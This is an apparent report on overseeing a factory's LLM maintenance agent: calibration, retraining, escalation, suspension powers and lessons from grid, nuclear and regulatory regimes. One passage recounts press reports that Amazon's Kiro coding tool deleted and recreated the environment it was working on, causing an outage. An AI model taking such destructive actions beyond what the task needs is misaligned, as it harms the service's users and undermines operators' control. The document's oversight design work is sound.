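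Random checks can find faults the agent misses, but they are very inefficient on machines that look healthy. In the earlier example, the chance of a fault when the agent gives no warning is about 1 in 1,900. A hundred inspections at $2,000 each would cost $200,000 and have about a 5% chance of finding anything. The plant would do better to sample cases just below the threshold at which the agent asks a person. If it inspects a random fifth of the cases where the agent puts the chance of a fault between 1% and 2%, each fault it finds represents about five faults in that range.

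For warnings above the threshold, the software could choose at random between stopping at once and running at reduced load for another hour under close watch. Engineers must first approve both options as safe, and the random choice should never apply to faults that could injure someone.

Evidence is easier to get from differences between people's decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses cases that one person would have stopped but another let continue. If the night supervisor stops the compressor at a 30% chance of a fault and the day supervisor waits for 50%, the day shift's records show what happens when it keeps running between those thresholds. This works only if similar cases reach both shifts. Warm afternoons would spoil the comparison because they occur only during the day shift.

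### Six things to correct

Engineers who have found a pattern still have to decide what to change.

| What they find | What to correct | What this leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads six degrees above a handheld thermometer | Sensor | False readings already in the training data |
| Warnings of "60%" are real 30% of the time | Stated probability | Telling the real warnings from the false ones |
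| A stop now costs twice as much | Threshold | Any error in the probability |
| New bearings fail at lower vibration | Model | Faulty sensors |
| An LLM agent mistakes a planned load test for a fault | Instructions | Situations the instructions don't mention |
| Nobody knows the cause yet | Agent's authority | The error itself |

People can easily confuse the probability that a machine will fail with the threshold for acting on it, which depends on what each mistake costs. For computer-controlled cutting machines, *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses representative costs of $25,000 for a missed failure, $5,000 for a repair made in time and $500 for a false alarm. At those costs, acting on a warning saves money on average once the chance of failure exceeds about 2.4%, compared with 13% for stopping the compressor. A plant that raises the threshold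 to compensate for exaggerated probabilities may make better decisions for a while, but the operator will still see the exaggerated probability on the screen.

Recalibrating a sensor can look like a change in the machine. In *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), which used data from Vestas wind turbines, a turbine appeared to produce the same power from less wind after a sensor recalibration. The log should therefore record every recalibration, so that the agent's model doesn't treat the jump as a fault or an improvement. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) proposes forecasting how many operating cycles remain before an instrument drifts past its limit. A technician would recalibrate the instrument when a cautious forecast falls within a safety margin.

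Retraining a model can take hours or days, including the time for new samples and laboratory work. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) suggests a temporary measure for models that estimate quantities a plant can't measure continuously. Separate software adds a correction of limited size to the model's output. If the evidence conflicts or the plant is in an unfamiliar state, the software shrinks the correction or removes it.

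### From 60% to 30%

Suppose the agent gave each of 50 bearings a 60% chance of a fault, and technicians inspected them and found faults in 15. If the true rate were 60%, 15 or fewer faults would occur less than once in 50,000 tries. The best estimate of the true rate is 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 18% to 45%.

With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the plant should ask when the chance of a fault is between 2% and 56%, and stop the compressor above that. Correcting the agent's 60% to 30% therefore changes the decision from stopping to asking. Stopping costs $80,000, while asking costs 10,000 + 124,000 × 0.3 = $47,200, so the correction saves $32,800 per warning. The whole range from 18% to 45% lies inside the band for asking, so the decision is the same anywhere in that range. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, though, the band ends at 25%, and stopping is still cheaper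 at 30%.

At $20,000 each, the 50 inspections cost $1 million, which the plant recovers after about 31 more warnings. The plant could have changed the rule after 20 inspections if six had found real faults, because the range would then have been about 12% to 54%, already below the stop threshold.

The inspections cover only the warnings at 60%. If the agent exaggerates the odds by the same factor at every level, a stated 80% should be about 53% and a stated 20% about 7%. An engineer should check this correction against inspections at those levels before applying it there. The 50 cases also have to be all the warnings at 60% or a random sample of them. If technicians inspected mainly the warnings they doubted, the 30% figure is too low.

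The corrected probability may also be accurate only temporarily. If the misplaced sensor caused the exaggeration, refitting it could make the agent's original 60% accurate again. A plant that still applied the correction would then underestimate how likely serious faults are. Engineers should fix the physical cause before recalculating the probability.

### How often should a plant retrain?

Studies show that industrial prediction models can become much less accurate when conditions change. Zhao and colleagues tested six models using seven months of records from the sintering plant, or 2,283 production cycles. They tested the models first on shuffled data, which largely removes the effect of time, and then on data in its real order. The table shows the average percentage error in predicting the sinter's chemical composition.

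| Model | Shuffled data | Real time order |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' model, which adapts to drift | 1.09% | 1.18% |
| Ventingformer | 1.25% | 2.79% |
| OB-ISSID | 1.31% | 13.57% |
| LSTM | 1.44% | 4.23% |
| Transformer | 1.65% | 2.25% |
| GRU-PLS | 1.74% | 4.61% |

An engineer who saw only the shuffled test would have thought all six models usable. The adaptive model's 1.18% also makes it look better than it is, because the composition hardly varies. With the data in its real order, the model explained only 23% of the variation on average, and for iron content it did worse than always guessing the average. The other five models did worse than that kind of guess on average across the five measures.

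A plant can adapt a model without retraining all of it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, predicted measurements of silicon wafers from sensor data at a chip factory. They kept the main model fixed and added two small correctors, which learned from each wafer once its true measurement was known. One adjusted the influence of sensor features that had shifted, and the other corrected errors specific to a machine or processing environment. On later data the models had not seen, this method performed 6.1% better than the best competing method on one dataset and 10.1% better on the other.

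Full retraining on a fixed schedule has worked well. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) used five years of data from a chemical product made by Merck. The data covered roughly 1,200 batches, including some from after a supplier had moved production to another site. Retraining every five batches, or about every ten days, without retuning the model's settings gave the best results under both sudden and gradual change. The study covered one quality measure of one product.

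Dasari's 3,933 simulated runs suggest why retraining only after an alarm can do worse than retraining on a regular schedule. Each run had a limited number of retrainings, and rules based on the error rate used most of them in response to random noise, before anything had changed. With the card-fraud records, a standard drift test used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 set-ups. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule was about 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the alarms on artificial data with sudden or gradual change. The alarms did better when old conditions kept returning. If the model also learned a little from every outcome, the choice of when to retrain made no practical difference.

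Scheduled retraining isn't always better. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a case study of computer capacity forecasts, retraining after a drift alarm was usually about as accurate as retraining monthly. A schedule is a sensible default for a model that gets a reliable result with every batch. But the compressor agent's data include only about ten real faults in 1,010 checks, so most scheduled retraining would add little information about failures.

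### When retraining makes the error worse

In the factory studies, an instrument or laboratory measured the result regardless of what the model predicted. But an agent that acts on its predictions changes the results it later learns from.

Suppose a certain vibration pattern leads to a breakdown 60% of the time if nobody intervenes. The first version of the agent has learned this, so it stops the compressor whenever the pattern appears. Technicians replace the bearing, and only 1% of these compressors then break down. If engineers train the second version only on records from this period, it learns that the pattern means a 1% risk. That is below the 2% threshold for asking, so the agent lets the compressor run. The breakdown rate returns to 60%, each case costs an average of $360,000 instead of $80,000, and the third version learns to stop the compressor again. *Model updating after interventions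 paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows mathematically that replacing a risk model in this way can cause these swings, and that a technically better model can perform worse.

Careless records can reinforce the opposite error. If the maintenance log lists every stop as a "prevented failure", all 50 warnings in the earlier case count as real, including the 35 false ones. An agent retrained on this log becomes more confident about stopping healthy machines.

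An agent can make its own predictions come true. If it keeps stopping a compressor to prevent damage, it may eventually cause that damage, because frequent restarts heat a large motor. Its warnings would then look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses the same danger in medicine, where a model can remain accurate after deployment while the treatment decisions based on it harm patients.

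The log should record each case as "fault confirmed", "no fault found" or "stopped, outcome unknown", along with what the agent did. Engineers should train the agent mainly on inspected cases, keep the records from before the agent was deployed and include the random checks. They should also compare each new version with the old one on cases that neither version influenced.

### Returning the agent to service

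A correction can introduce a new error, so the agent shouldn't get its full authority back as soon as somebody has changed something. ASD's ACSC recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it or take it back. CISA advises testing on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant. Neither guide gives numerical criteria. For the compressor, the stages might be:

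| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced authority | Current version asks before every stop | Engineers have found and corrected the cause |
| Replay | Corrected version runs on recordings only | Detects at least 18 of 20 recorded faults and orders at most 20 stops in 1,000 healthy checks |
| Parallel running | Corrected version makes decisions that nobody carries out | Four weeks without the old error, including warm afternoons |
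| Limited release | May stop one compressor, on the day shift, once a day | Enough inspected stops with few mistakes |
| Full authority | May act within its original limits | Chart stays below its limit |

The agent keeps its reduced authority while engineers replay recordings on a separate copy of it. The recordings should include the cases that exposed the error, but engineers should hold some back from the supplier, because a model trained on the test cases can pass without having improved. A test of 20 faults is too small to measure the detection rate precisely, since an agent that detects 18 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

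Operators shouldn't see the agent's decisions during parallel running, because they might act on them, and then nobody would learn what would have happened otherwise. The four weeks also have to include the conditions that caused the error. A correction made in October for a fault on warm afternoons may have to wait until spring for a proper test, unless engineers can warm the sensor artificially.

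During a limited release, it is hard to show statistically that an agent's stops are reliable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of its stops are wrong, the agent would need 29 correct stops in a row. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would have only a 23% chance of achieving this, and at one stop a week the test would take more than six months. The plant will probably have to accept weaker evidence. To compensate, it can use the chart with the lower limit of 10 for the first months and return the agent to reduced authority at the first signal. The person who approves each step should know how weak the evidence is.

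### When the supplier changes the model

A plant can test a supplier's update before approving it only if it knows about the update. Vyas and colleagues warn in their tutorial that a supplier of cloud-based LLMs may change a model without notice. They recommend pinning the model, which means specifying an exact version instead of "the latest", and logging the version with every decision. Engineers can then group errors by version and see whether a run of false stops began with an update. The cumulative-sum chart should restart at zero with each new version, or the old version's errors will be included in the new version's total.

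When the plant tests an updated agent on recorded faults, Vyas and colleagues would pass it if the validator accepts its proposed actions, even if it words them differently from the old version. They also advise keeping the format of the agent's commands fixed, because an update is more likely to break the format than the reasoning, and software can easily detect a broken format.

Pinning relies on the supplier to keep the version unchanged and available. A plant can check that it hasn't changed by replaying the same 100 recordings every week. LLM outputs vary somewhat from run to run, so a few different results mean little. But if the validator accepted 95 of the 100 proposals last week and accepts 80 this week, something has probably changed, and the agent should go back to asking before every stop. Suppliers also eventually retire old versions, so the plant needs to test a replacement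 while the pinned one is still available.

Some problems will appear first at a supplier's other customers. CISA advises plant owners to require suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A plant with one compressor might need months to detect an error that a supplier with 500 similar machines could find in days.

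## Who reviews repeated faults, and who can suspend the agent?

Suppose the compressor agent orders a false stop on a warm Tuesday and another eight days later. Different operators are on shift, and each logs the stop accurately without knowing about the other. Somebody has to notice that the two stops are alike and have the authority to act before a third. The best-documented ways of organising this come from electricity grids and nuclear power stations, and deal with conventional equipment. For AI agents, there are official guides, laws that mostly don't apply yet, and disputed press reports about Amazon.

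### From the shift log to the regulator

The table shows how the plant might escalate a repeated fault. A governance body is a committee with authority to restrict, suspend or approve an AI system across an organisation. The triggers and deadlines are invented, except those for the regulator, which the law sets.

| Who | Trigger | Evidence | Powers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any wrong or puzzling action | Readings, the agent's stated reason, what the operator saw | Suspend the agent on that machine | Suspend at once, log by end of shift |
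| Process engineer | Any suspension or confirmed false stop | Bearing inspection, separate temperature reading, similar log entries | Make the agent ask before every stop, on all similar machines | One working day |
| Joint review | Second similar mistake, or a statistical signal | Full agent log, model version, maintenance records | Order tests and repairs, extend the restriction | Meet in three working days, report in 14 days |
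| Governance body | Review has reported or missed its deadline, or the fault may affect other sites | Review's report, test results, any disagreement | Suspend the agent everywhere, change its permissions, restore its authority | Three working days |
| Regulator | Incident that the law makes reportable | Whatever the law specifies | Set by law | Set by law |

These stages determine what happens to the agent, separately from the escalation ladder, which determines within minutes what happens to the machine. Each stage can restrict the agent more widely than the one before, but only the governance body can restore the agent's authority.

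Two similar mistakes justify a meeting even though they don't prove a common cause, because a meeting costs perhaps $1,000 and another false stop costs $80,000. After each confirmed false stop, software can search the past 90 days for others with the same machine, sensor, stated reason or weather, so that operators don't have to remember old entries. This works only if the log has a fixed field for each of these.

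People can easily destroy the evidence while fixing the problem. A technician who finds the temperature sensor too close to the motor should photograph it and measure the gap before moving it. Engineers should save the agent's exact version and settings before anyone updates it. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

The pressure to restart causes similar trouble on electricity grids. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) found that owners often switch equipment back on quickly, before diagnosing the fault thoroughly, so the same fault can recur. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in a region that includes much of the Great Lakes area, advises owners to arrange the outage time they need for troubleshooting. In the hypothetical plant, an extra hour of downtime costs $20,000, so an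 hour of diagnosis pays for itself if it has more than a 25% chance of preventing another false stop.

### Who belongs in the joint review?

Operators know what the machine looked and sounded like. Maintenance staff know what they found when they opened it and which parts had recently been replaced. Process engineers can say whether the readings were physically plausible. The model's owner, the employee responsible for the agent's performance, brings the agent's logs and test results. The supplier knows how the model works and whether other customers have seen the same fault.

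CISA lists senior leaders, technical experts and cybersecurity teams as the key people in AI governance, along with suppliers where necessary. The security team matters because an intruder who alters readings can produce the same pattern as a badly fitted sensor. The list doesn't name operators, but CISA separately recommends regular review sessions with operators, suppliers and governance boards. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, wants control engineers and operations staff involved from the start. It warns that data scientists may approve models that the engineers who own the process never review.

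The supplier should give evidence but have no vote on whether the agent stays restricted, because it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The model's owner may have a similar interest, so a process engineer is probably a better chair. If the members disagree about the cause, the report should record the disagreement and describe the test that would resolve it.

The Australian Government's standard still requires one person to answer for the outcome. It also suggests keeping records that trace accountability to individual actions, and defining who is accountable for data from outside systems. In the plant, that would mean naming someone responsible for the temperature reading before it reaches the agent.

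### Looking for causes with CAST

ASD's ACSC recommends investigating incidents with CAST (causal analysis based on system theory). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method. It treats an accident as a failure of control, where control includes procedures, training and management as well as machinery. If a part broke, investigators also ask why nothing else prevented the loss.

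The reviewers first describe the loss and the events leading to it without assigning blame. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each controller in the diagram, human or software, they work out what it was supposed to prevent, what information it had and why its action made sense given that information. Next they look for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication, incentives or gradual changes in how people work. Finally, they recommend changes and assign someone to check that the changes work.

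Here is how the middle part might look for the false stops.

| Controller | What it should have prevented | Why it didn't | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Badly fitted sensor | Work order gave no distance from the motor | Add a drawing and a second person's check |
| Agent and validator | Stop on a false reading | Both used the same sensor | Add an independent measurement |
| Operator | Approval of a needless stop | Screen showed only the agent's sensor | Show the second measurement too |
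| Process engineer | Repeat of the first false stop | Log recorded it as a "prevented failure" | Inspect the bearing before recording a result |
| Supplier | Known weakness reaching customers | Plant never sent its false-stop records | Share them every month |

If an investigation ended with "technician error", the plant would move the sensor and perhaps retrain the technician, but the next technician would get the same work order. The table leads to five changes, four of which would also help with faults unrelated to this sensor's position.

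ASD's ACSC also recommends a companion method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), for finding such problems before they cause a loss. Analysts using STPA ask when it would be unsafe to give each command, withhold it, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. For a stop command, this would identify both the missed failure and the stop in the middle of a batch. After a repeated fault, the plant could use STPA to check the agent's other commands for the same weakness.

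Neither method gives the probability of a cause or proves that a correction works. Both also take time and trained people, so a plant would probably reserve a full CAST investigation for costly or unexplained faults. ASD's ACSC recommends CAST for security incidents and says both methods also suit safety, but it cites no trial of either on agents in a plant.

### How grid owners investigate faulty trips

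A protective relay detects a problem such as a short circuit and opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Like the compressor agent, it can act when nothing is wrong, fail to act when something is, or act too late. The electricity industry calls all three misoperations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory rules for investigating them in its standard PRC-004-6, the version described here, which took effect in the United States in April 2021.

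NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* gives the owner of the breaker 120 days to determine whether its own protection equipment misoperated. If the equipment has several owners and the breaker owner can't rule out a misoperation but doesn't find the cause in its own part, it has to notify the others within the same 120 days. They then have until 60 days after the notice or 120 days after the event, whichever is later, to check their own parts.

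Once an owner identifies a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan and assess whether the plan also applies to its other equipment, including at other locations. Alternatively, it can declare that it will take no action and explain why the correction is beyond its control or wouldn't make the grid more reliable. The owner has to carry out any plan it writes and update it if the timetable changes.

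Suppose a relay wrongly opens a breaker on March 1. The owner has 120 days, until June 29, to identify the misoperation. If it finds the cause on June 29, the plan is due on August 28, almost six months after the event. The standard sets no general deadline for completing the repair, but it requires dated evidence for every step. It also grades violations by lateness. Missing the 120-day deadline by up to 30 days is the mildest violation, and missing it by more than 60 days is the most severe.

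The 60-day period starts only when the owner finds a cause, so a misoperation that nobody can explain never triggers a plan. An earlier version of the standard required owners to keep investigating such cases at regular intervals, but NERC has retired that requirement. ReliabilityFirst attributes 17% of its region's misoperations from 2020 to 2024 to "unknown" or "other" causes, and warns that those with unknown causes are at high risk of recurring. An agent's rules should explicitly require the governance body to decide what the agent may do in the meantime if the joint review finds no cause within 14 days.

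### Have the grid rules reduced mistakes?

NERC also collects figures on how often protection systems operate, so it can calculate an error rate. The figures up to 2024 come from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). The 2025 figures come from MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026), which covers a central region, and WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the western one.

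| Area | Period | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| All regions | 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |
| ReliabilityFirst | 2020 | 1,878 | 204 | 10.9% |
| ReliabilityFirst | 2024 | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Northeast | 2023 | 1,752 | 145 | 8.3% |
| Northeast | 2024 | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| MRO | 2025 | 3,127 | 198 | 6.3% |
| WECC | October–December 2025 | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% |

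The overall misoperation rate has fallen slowly. In the western region, WECC's *Misoperations Rate* (2025) reports a decade-long decline to 4.55% in 2024. ReliabilityFirst's region improved more than the average, and its number of operations hardly changed, so the drop in misoperations isn't simply due to fewer operations. Engineers from the region's companies review each other's reports every quarter, and ReliabilityFirst believes this helps. That is plausible, but owners were also replacing old relays and updating old designs, and there is no comparison group without the reviews.

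In the Northeast, however, the rate rose in 2024. NERC attributes part of the increase to flooding, a change in one company's reporting, and equipment that misoperated again before its owner had finished the corrective plan. An agent could also repeat an error before its corrective plan is finished. The rate also rose because the total number of operations, its denominator, fell. Similarly, an agent that makes five false stops a year will have a higher false-stop rate if better maintenance reduces the number of justified stops, so a governance body should see both counts as well as the rate.

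MRO attributes 49% of its 78 misoperations in summer 2025 to human error, most often incorrect settings, and 36% to equipment failure. Reviewers of an agent should therefore check thresholds, sensor labels and recent maintenance before assuming the model is at fault.

NERC also gives each misoperation an impact score of up to 1.0, based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the kind of misoperation and the cause. An unknown cause raises the score because the misoperation is more likely to recur. In 2024, a misoperation in ReliabilityFirst's region scored 0.94 when a mistake left over from earlier work kept protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault. A plant could use a similar score to decide which of its agent's mistakes the governance body reviews first. According to NERC (2026), a small group is also preparing an annual analysis of misoperations for protection engineers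 that goes beyond counts, with the first due by the end of 2026.

### The nuclear Maintenance Rule

US nuclear power stations respond to repeated equipment failures with closer supervision under the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, which has applied since 1996. Most equipment stays under ordinary preventive maintenance as long as the operating company can show that this keeps it reliable. Equipment that doesn't meet this standard moves into a stricter category, called (a)(1) after its paragraph in the rule. The company then sets goals for the equipment, monitors it against them and takes corrective action if the equipment misses them.

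Under NUMARC 93-01, an industry guideline that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed, a company considers the stricter category when equipment exceeds its limit for failures or downtime, or when a failure that maintenance should have prevented happens again. The equipment can return to ordinary supervision after it has met its goals for long enough, for example over three successive test periods when tests take place at least every six months. The rule also requires the company to evaluate its whole maintenance programme at least once every refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between evaluations.

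The guideline recommends that an expert panel decide which equipment matters most for safety. Its members have experience in operations, maintenance, engineering and risk analysis. They start from a computer model of how accidents could happen. Under one common test, a piece of equipment is significant if the estimated risk of damage to the reactor core would at least double if that equipment were certain to fail. The panel can add equipment that the model underrates, for instance because the model covers only some operating states. At many stations, the panel also reviews decisions to move equipment into or out of the stricter category.

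For the compressor agent, the ordinary limit might be two confirmed false stops in six months, with no repeat from the same cause. If the agent exceeded that limit, it would need approval before every stop. It would stay under closer supervision until it met a written goal set by the panel, such as three months without a false temperature alarm, including some warm afternoons. Writing the goal down makes it harder for a manager to declare the problem solved just because production is behind schedule.

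### What carries over to agents?

A plant can copy several parts of these regimes almost unchanged: dated evidence, a deadline for each step, a check of other locations, and a stricter category with written conditions for leaving it. The option to declare a fault not worth correcting is also useful, provided somebody signs the decision and gives a reason.

The grid deadlines are too long, however. An agent that checks the compressor every hour makes 2,880 decisions in 120 days and may repeat its mistake many times. The plant therefore has to restrict the agent first and investigate afterwards.

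A relay is also easier to investigate than an LLM agent. Engineers can feed it the recorded currents and see whether it trips again, and its settings normally stay the same until someone changes them. The agent may respond differently to the same readings, and its supplier may update it overnight. A grid owner can usually tell from the recordings whether there was a fault on the line, but someone has to open the compressor to find out whether the bearing was sound.

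Companies that run grids and nuclear stations mostly control the settings and maintenance of their own equipment, but a factory may have no access to the internals of its supplier's model. The contract therefore has to require the supplier to attend reviews, provide logs and disclose similar faults elsewhere. A flawed model can also affect every plant that uses it within hours, while relays of the same type may have different settings.

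Grid companies report misoperations to a common body, which can compare reports from different owners and spot shared faults. CISA points AI users only to voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. A false stop caused by a misplaced sensor is neither, so operators at other plants may never hear of it.

### Amazon's reviews of AI-assisted changes

The closest public example of a company reacting to repeated AI-related faults comes from software. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool made by AWS, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of one AWS service in December 2025. Engineers had let the tool make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and not the AI. It said it had since added safeguards,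 including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

In March, the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, and that an internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that the meeting was part of its regular review of operations, that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code.

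The public record doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the AI. The two accounts of the December interruption are compatible, because the tool chose a destructive action and the permissions allowed it. A CAST investigation would examine both, since a plant may leave the agent's behaviour unexamined if it files such a case under "user error", or leave the permissions too broad if it files the case under "AI error".

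Requiring a second person's approval is a sensible first reaction, but it may not be enough. A senior engineer who has to approve dozens of changes a day could become as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Narrower permissions avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's attention. No public figures show whether Amazon's changes reduced outages.

### What standards and bank guidance add

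ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. A company that follows it has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, monitor them, carry out internal audits and have senior management review the results. When something doesn't meet the requirements, the company has to deal with it, look for the cause, and check whether similar problems exist elsewhere and whether its correction worked.

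That is close to what PRC-004 requires, but without the deadlines. The standard sets no limit on false stops and doesn't specify whether the night operator may switch off the agent. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for such decisions, not that the decisions are good. CISA also warns that current international AI standards are mostly suited to IT, not OT.

US banks have long supervised models that make costly mistakes. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks for "effective challenge". This means critical review by people who understand the model, are independent of those who built it and have enough influence to get it changed. In April 2026, regulators replaced that guidance with a revised version that does not cover generative or agentic AI, and neither version binds factories.

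The three conditions are still a good test of a joint review. An operator may be independent of the supplier but unable to read the model's logs. The model's owner understands the logs but may not be independent, having perhaps chosen the model. An outside consultant may be independent and understand the logs but have no power to change anything. If no reviewer meets all three conditions, the governance body should appoint someone who does.

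### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the companies that supply and use "high-risk" AI systems. Most agents that only schedule jobs or save energy in a factory probably don't count. An agent can be high-risk in three main ways:

- It is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain other critical infrastructure.
- It is a safety component of a product, such as some pressure equipment, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess.
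- It assigns tasks to workers on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance.

A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. An agent that tunes a power station to save fuel isn't automatically a safety component, but one that shuts down equipment to protect people probably is. In the hypothetical plant, the separate safety instrumented system handles hazards, so the compressor agent is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if it also assigned night calls to technicians based on how quickly each had worked in the past. Machinery also has its own EU regulation, so a supplier that builds AI into a machine has to check how the two laws apply together.

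| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Supplier, by design | People can understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, override it and stop it safely |
| 26 | Company using the system | Follow the instructions, give oversight to trained people with authority, keep logs for at least six months, suspend use and notify the supplier and authorities if the system may pose a risk |
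| 72 | Supplier | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Supplier | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The supplier must report it as soon as it establishes a link to the AI, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure. The company using the system must tell the supplier immediately. Until the supplier has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system, for example by replacing the faulty model, in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

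Five false stops on a packing line would almost certainly not be a serious incident under the law, even if they cost $400,000. The plant therefore still needs its own reviews to deal with costly mistakes that harm nobody.

These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A plant that signs a five-year contract now should still ask for the logs, the stop function and the incident reports, because the duties will probably begin before the contract ends.

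### Are committees too slow?

A committee that meets once a month is too slow to stop an agent that makes mistakes daily. Suppose only the governance body could suspend the compressor agent, and it took two weeks to decide. With one false stop each working day, the plant would lose $800,000 before the agent was suspended.

The operator should be able to suspend the agent at once, leaving the committee to decide only on its return. The committee would take just as long, but the delay would cost much less. If the operator suspends the agent after the first false stop, the plant loses $80,000 plus the agent's savings for the two weeks. At an assumed $5,000 a day, those savings come to $70,000, which brings the total loss to $150,000.

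The objection is still partly valid. Operators will sometimes suspend an agent that is working properly. If they do so once a month and the committee takes two weeks to review each suspension, the agent is out of use for 168 days a year and the plant loses $840,000 in savings. If each review takes three days, the loss falls to $180,000. Operators may also hesitate to suspend the agent if they know it will stay off for weeks and the production manager will complain.

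The governance body therefore needs a fast procedure for simple cases. Two of its members, such as the operations manager and a safety engineer, could be on call to restore the agent within a day if the review has found the cause, somebody has corrected it and the agent has passed its tests. Both would have to agree, and neither could be the supplier or the model's owner. The full governance body would decide if the cause is unknown, the agent has been suspended for the same reason before or the fault may affect other sites.

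Often the operator can suspend only the permission that caused the trouble instead of switching the agent off. The agent then keeps scheduling jobs but has to ask before it stops the compressor. With a good reviewer, this restriction may have no downside.

If the committee misses its deadline, the restriction should stay in place. Otherwise, a busy or divided committee could restore the agent's authority without deciding to. This rule will be hardest to keep when nobody can explain the fault, because there is no repair to approve and the pressure to resume grows each week. In that case, the committee can either keep the agent at reduced authority indefinitely, or restore its authority and record who accepted the risk and how many more false stops would end the trial.
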